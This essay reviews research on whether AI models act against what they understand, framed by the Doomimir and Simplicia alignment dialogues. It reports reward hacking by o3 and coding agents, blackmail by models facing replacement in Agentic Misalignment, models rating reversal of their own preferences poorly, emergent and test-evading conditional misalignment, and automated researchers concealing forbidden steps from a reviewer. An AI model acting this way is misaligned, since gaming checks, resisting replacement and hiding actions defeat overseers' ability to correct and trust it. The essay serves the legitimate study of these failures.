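Doomimir cites evolution, which selected people for reproduction but produced people who use contraceptives. Simplicia thinks he is comparing the wrong things. We eat, have sex, make friends and tell stories as our ancestors did, so in her view *behaviour* carried over quite well from the ancestral environment to the modern one. He replies that it looks that way to her because she has human tastes, and that an AI might likewise satisfy its drives in new ways that seem natural to it and horrible to us. In *The Standard Analogy*, a later dialogue between the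 two, she accuses him of refusing on principle to accept "We train for X and get X" as a step in any plan, although developers do this all the time.

Simplicia claims only that ordinary engineering isn't certain to fail. She expects simple obedience to break down somewhere on the way to superintelligence. For example, a servant who enjoyed taking orders and could control minds might make its employer bossier. She wants to know when this starts to happen and in what kinds of system, but neither she nor the other speaker knows.

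One reader rejects the actress analogy, arguing that as models improved from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the extra intelligence went directly into predicting text, with no sign of a hidden agent doing the predicting. Another reader replies that people solve many tasks by first finding something out, which a model can't do if it has to produce the next token immediately. This second reader expects that language models alone won't reach human-level ability and that developers will build more agentic systems around them. Developers have since built such systems, and most of the evidence below on cheating comes from models that use tools and work through tasks in many steps.

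### When a model says one thing and does another

A commenter on the dialogue argues that Simplicia's conversation with GPT-4 didn't test shutdown, because she and the model only exchanged text about it and nobody tried to shut anything down. A better test would be to give an AI agent a goal, let it start work, insert the observation that the user is about to turn it off, and watch what it plans and does. Someone else suggests giving a model a command that supposedly deletes it for good, telling it to shut itself down, and seeing whether it uses the command. A third person points out that researchers could measure how well a model's answers about what it would do match what it does.

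Telling knowledge from motivation therefore takes two measurements.

| What the model says the user wants | What the model does | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The right thing | Acts accordingly | It knows, and may care or may have another reason to comply |
| The right thing | Acts against it | It knows, but something else decided the action |
| The wrong thing | Acts against what the user wants | It may have misunderstood |

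The middle row is the most informative, but "something else" could mean several things. A model may have a competing goal or a habit that training rewarded, or it may fail to use what it knows when it acts. Similarly, a driver who knows the speed limit may still break it because they are in a hurry or haven't looked at the speedometer.

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 model had interfered with the scoring of some programming tasks instead of doing the intended work. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. METR then asked the model ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no each time.

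So ignorance of what people wanted doesn't explain o3's cheating. It is less clear whether o3 had the user's wishes in mind while it cheated, because the question came later and may have first made it think about them. A suspicious question can also lead a model to confess regardless of what it did, so it would help to know how o3 answers after honest work. Still, the result fits Yudkowsky's distinction well. o3 probably cheated because training on automatically scored tasks had rewarded it for passing tests, much as the homeowner's approval rewarded the builder for painting over the damp.

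The behaviour occurs in several models and outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models in eight settings, with and without code, some requiring a single reply and others many steps. Every frontier model in the study exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring, and Grok 4 did so most often. *EvilGenie* (2025) reported explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and some misaligned behaviour by those two and Google's Gemini CLI.

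*EvilGenie* also compared ways of catching the cheating. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. Language models can therefore recognise this kind of cheating in another system's work, but that doesn't show that a particular agent recognised its own cheating at the time. These two studies are better evidence of how widespread the cheating is than of what the models knew.

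In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied behavior more harmful than cheating on tests. They gave sixteen models from several developers the job of handling email at fictional companies. In some versions, the model learned that the company planned to replace it, or that the company's aims now conflicted with the goal it had been assigned. Models from every developer sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an executive, and some acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was unethical. Telling the models not to do such things made the behavior less common but didn't stop it.

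The researchers designed these situations to leave few good options, so the rates don't predict what happens in ordinary use. A critic could also say that the models were finishing a story in which blackmail was the obvious next scene. But if roleplay can explain bad behaviour here, it can also explain Simplicia's polite GPT-4, and an agent that can send real emails does the same damage whether or not it is playing a part. In another test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in about 55 percent of runs where it said it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it said it was being tested. The researchers didn't control what it believed, so the belief may not have caused the difference. If it did, tests that a model can recognise will make it look better behaved than it is.

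### Whether models have preferences of their own

The cheating experiments show that something other than the user's intention can govern a model's actions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether that something looks like a utility function. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent between the two outcomes.

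They then assumed that a model's utility for an outcome $x$ varies from one question to the next around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The chance that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average for $x$ is higher by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose $x$ about 84 percent of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

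The fit improved as models became larger. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which museum painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

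Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their data show that the models' answers are coherent, but a historian who knew Queen Victoria well enough could also rank all 500 outcomes coherently, as she would have, without sharing any of her opinions. Larger models' answers also resembled one another more, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. We should expect this whether the models are acquiring similar values or getting better at predicting the same texts.

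Some results are hard to explain as good predictions of what people say. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly. The exact ratio shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on fitting a logarithmic curve, where going from one life to ten adds as much value as going from ten to a hundred. The contradiction matters more, because a developer who relied on the model's stated principles would mispredict its choices.

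But the choices in these tests are also verbal. The tests mainly used stated preferences, and even in the painting question, the model only names a painting. We don't know whether a GPT-4o agent distributing medical aid would follow the exchange rates implied by its choices in the tests, its stated belief in equality, or the instructions of the charity that deployed it.

The results on accepting correction have the same limitation. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had been reversed. This is some evidence against treating Simplicia's conversation as typical. However, the researchers say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. Larger models were also less inclined to favour outcomes that would give them coercive power.

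### Whether traits change together

Bensinger doubted that good traits tend to occur together, while 1a3orn thought they might. Researchers have since tested whether training a model on one trait changes its others, mostly by training models to behave worse.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. It also began to give harmful advice, praise Nazis and assert that AIs should enslave humans, which the researchers call *emergent misalignment*. On eight open questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before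 the training. For GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

In the most revealing control, the user explicitly asked for the same insecure code, for example to teach a class about security. A model trained on those examples didn't become misaligned in the same way. Since the code was identical, the difference must come from what the request implied about the assistant. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the assistant's perceived intent. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program without saying so is probably malicious, and the model trained without such requests seems to have learned to behave like that kind of person in general.

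*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, personal finance and car maintenance misaligned it more than training it on insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones, perhaps because they look more like deceit. The paper also reports that training on insecure code strengthened an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona", which then became active on unrelated questions. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four model families tested, including the much newer Qwen3.5.

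These results count against a sharp separation between what a model knows about people and how it acts. The model's understanding of what a malicious person is like, which it must have learned by predicting human writing, appears to have shaped its behavior across many subjects. The results also count against Bensinger's claim as applied to current models, because training on one narrow habit produced a whole set of others.

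This is good news only if the link works in both directions. Betley and colleagues mention that a small amount of further training on harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different field. The bad traits are also less unified than the quotations suggest. About 80 percent of the trained GPT-4o's answers to the eight questions were still acceptable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict how well aligned each answer would be from how the model represented the question before the harmful training. So the pattern depends on associations the model already had, which developers didn't choose.

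Apparent fixes may also hide the problem. Earlier work had suggested that emergent misalignment needed at least 75 percent of the code examples to be insecure, so diluting them with harmless data looked like a remedy. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned on the standard questions whatever the mixture, but it gave misaligned answers when instructions about coding came first. It gave more of these answers when its training data contained more insecure code. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 followed a similar pattern.

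These models had learned to behave one way in contexts that resembled the bad examples and another way elsewhere. They could do this without hiding anything on purpose. But a developer who ran only the standard test would mistakenly release the model, just as they would with a strategic AI.

Emergent misalignment also differs from the danger that Yudkowsky describes. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that recommends something dangerous to one user and praises a dictator to the next isn't pursuing a plan, and its misalignment is easy to notice. The π-calculating AI would pursue a plan without revealing it. These experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how training spreads traits, but very little about whether training produces a stable goal that conflicts with the intended one.

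### Training the failures away

If current models often act against what they understand, developers may still be able to correct them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. They define deception as a model stating something it knows to be false when someone pressures it, which is a case of a model acting against what it understands.

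Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes applying it to a small model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and saw the resulting scores before trying again. It couldn't use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

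Going from 0.6 to 0.9 closes three-quarters of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, which penalizes uneven results. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

The leading methods improved the small models on all ten failures, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Those chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of a series of open-ended conversations designed to provoke it. Training against a single benchmark didn't generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered. In a separate trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and its scores for the ten failures came close to those of the released model.

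This is the best evidence here for 1a3orn's view that developers can train for good conduct and get it, and it weakens the claim that nobody knows how to steer a model's dispositions towards anything specific. Models of this size are unlikely to be plotting to pass the tests, and the improvements carried over to situations that nobody had trained on. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that people can already measure. They contrast these with problems such as extracting a model's hidden knowledge, where mistaken human judgment could let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed. Their method needs a test that distinguishes good behaviour from bad, and in the hardest cases for alignment the two look the same.

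The automated researchers also had rules to follow, so their behavior provides a second test of the same question. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their runs and discarded the 2.4 percent (about 38) in which they detected cheating. In some of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, which could look like sloppy science. In others, it had built training data to imitate the benchmark or concealed a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Concealment is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because an agent has little reason to hide a step unless it somehow represents that the reviewer would object. The figure excludes any cheating that the monitors missed.

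So an agent capable of useful alignment research followed its instructions in the great majority of runs but sometimes broke them, apparently knowingly. That doesn't meet the commenter's standard of robust caring, even if an employer might tolerate it from a new recruit. The standard requires good behaviour to hold when the system has more freedom and more to gain.

A participant in the 2024 thread proposed a harder test and asked Yudkowsky whether passing it would contradict his theory. The model would be about as intelligent as a person in the top 1 percent and able to do a variety of remote jobs and pursue coherent goals over several months. To pass, it would have to carry out instructions as people mean them and let its users change it or switch it off. Such behavior would be much stronger evidence than a polite conversation about shutdown, though the model would still depend on its developers'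 approval. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the agents worked for at most 48 hours, started a fresh session for each attempt, and had a monitor reading their code.
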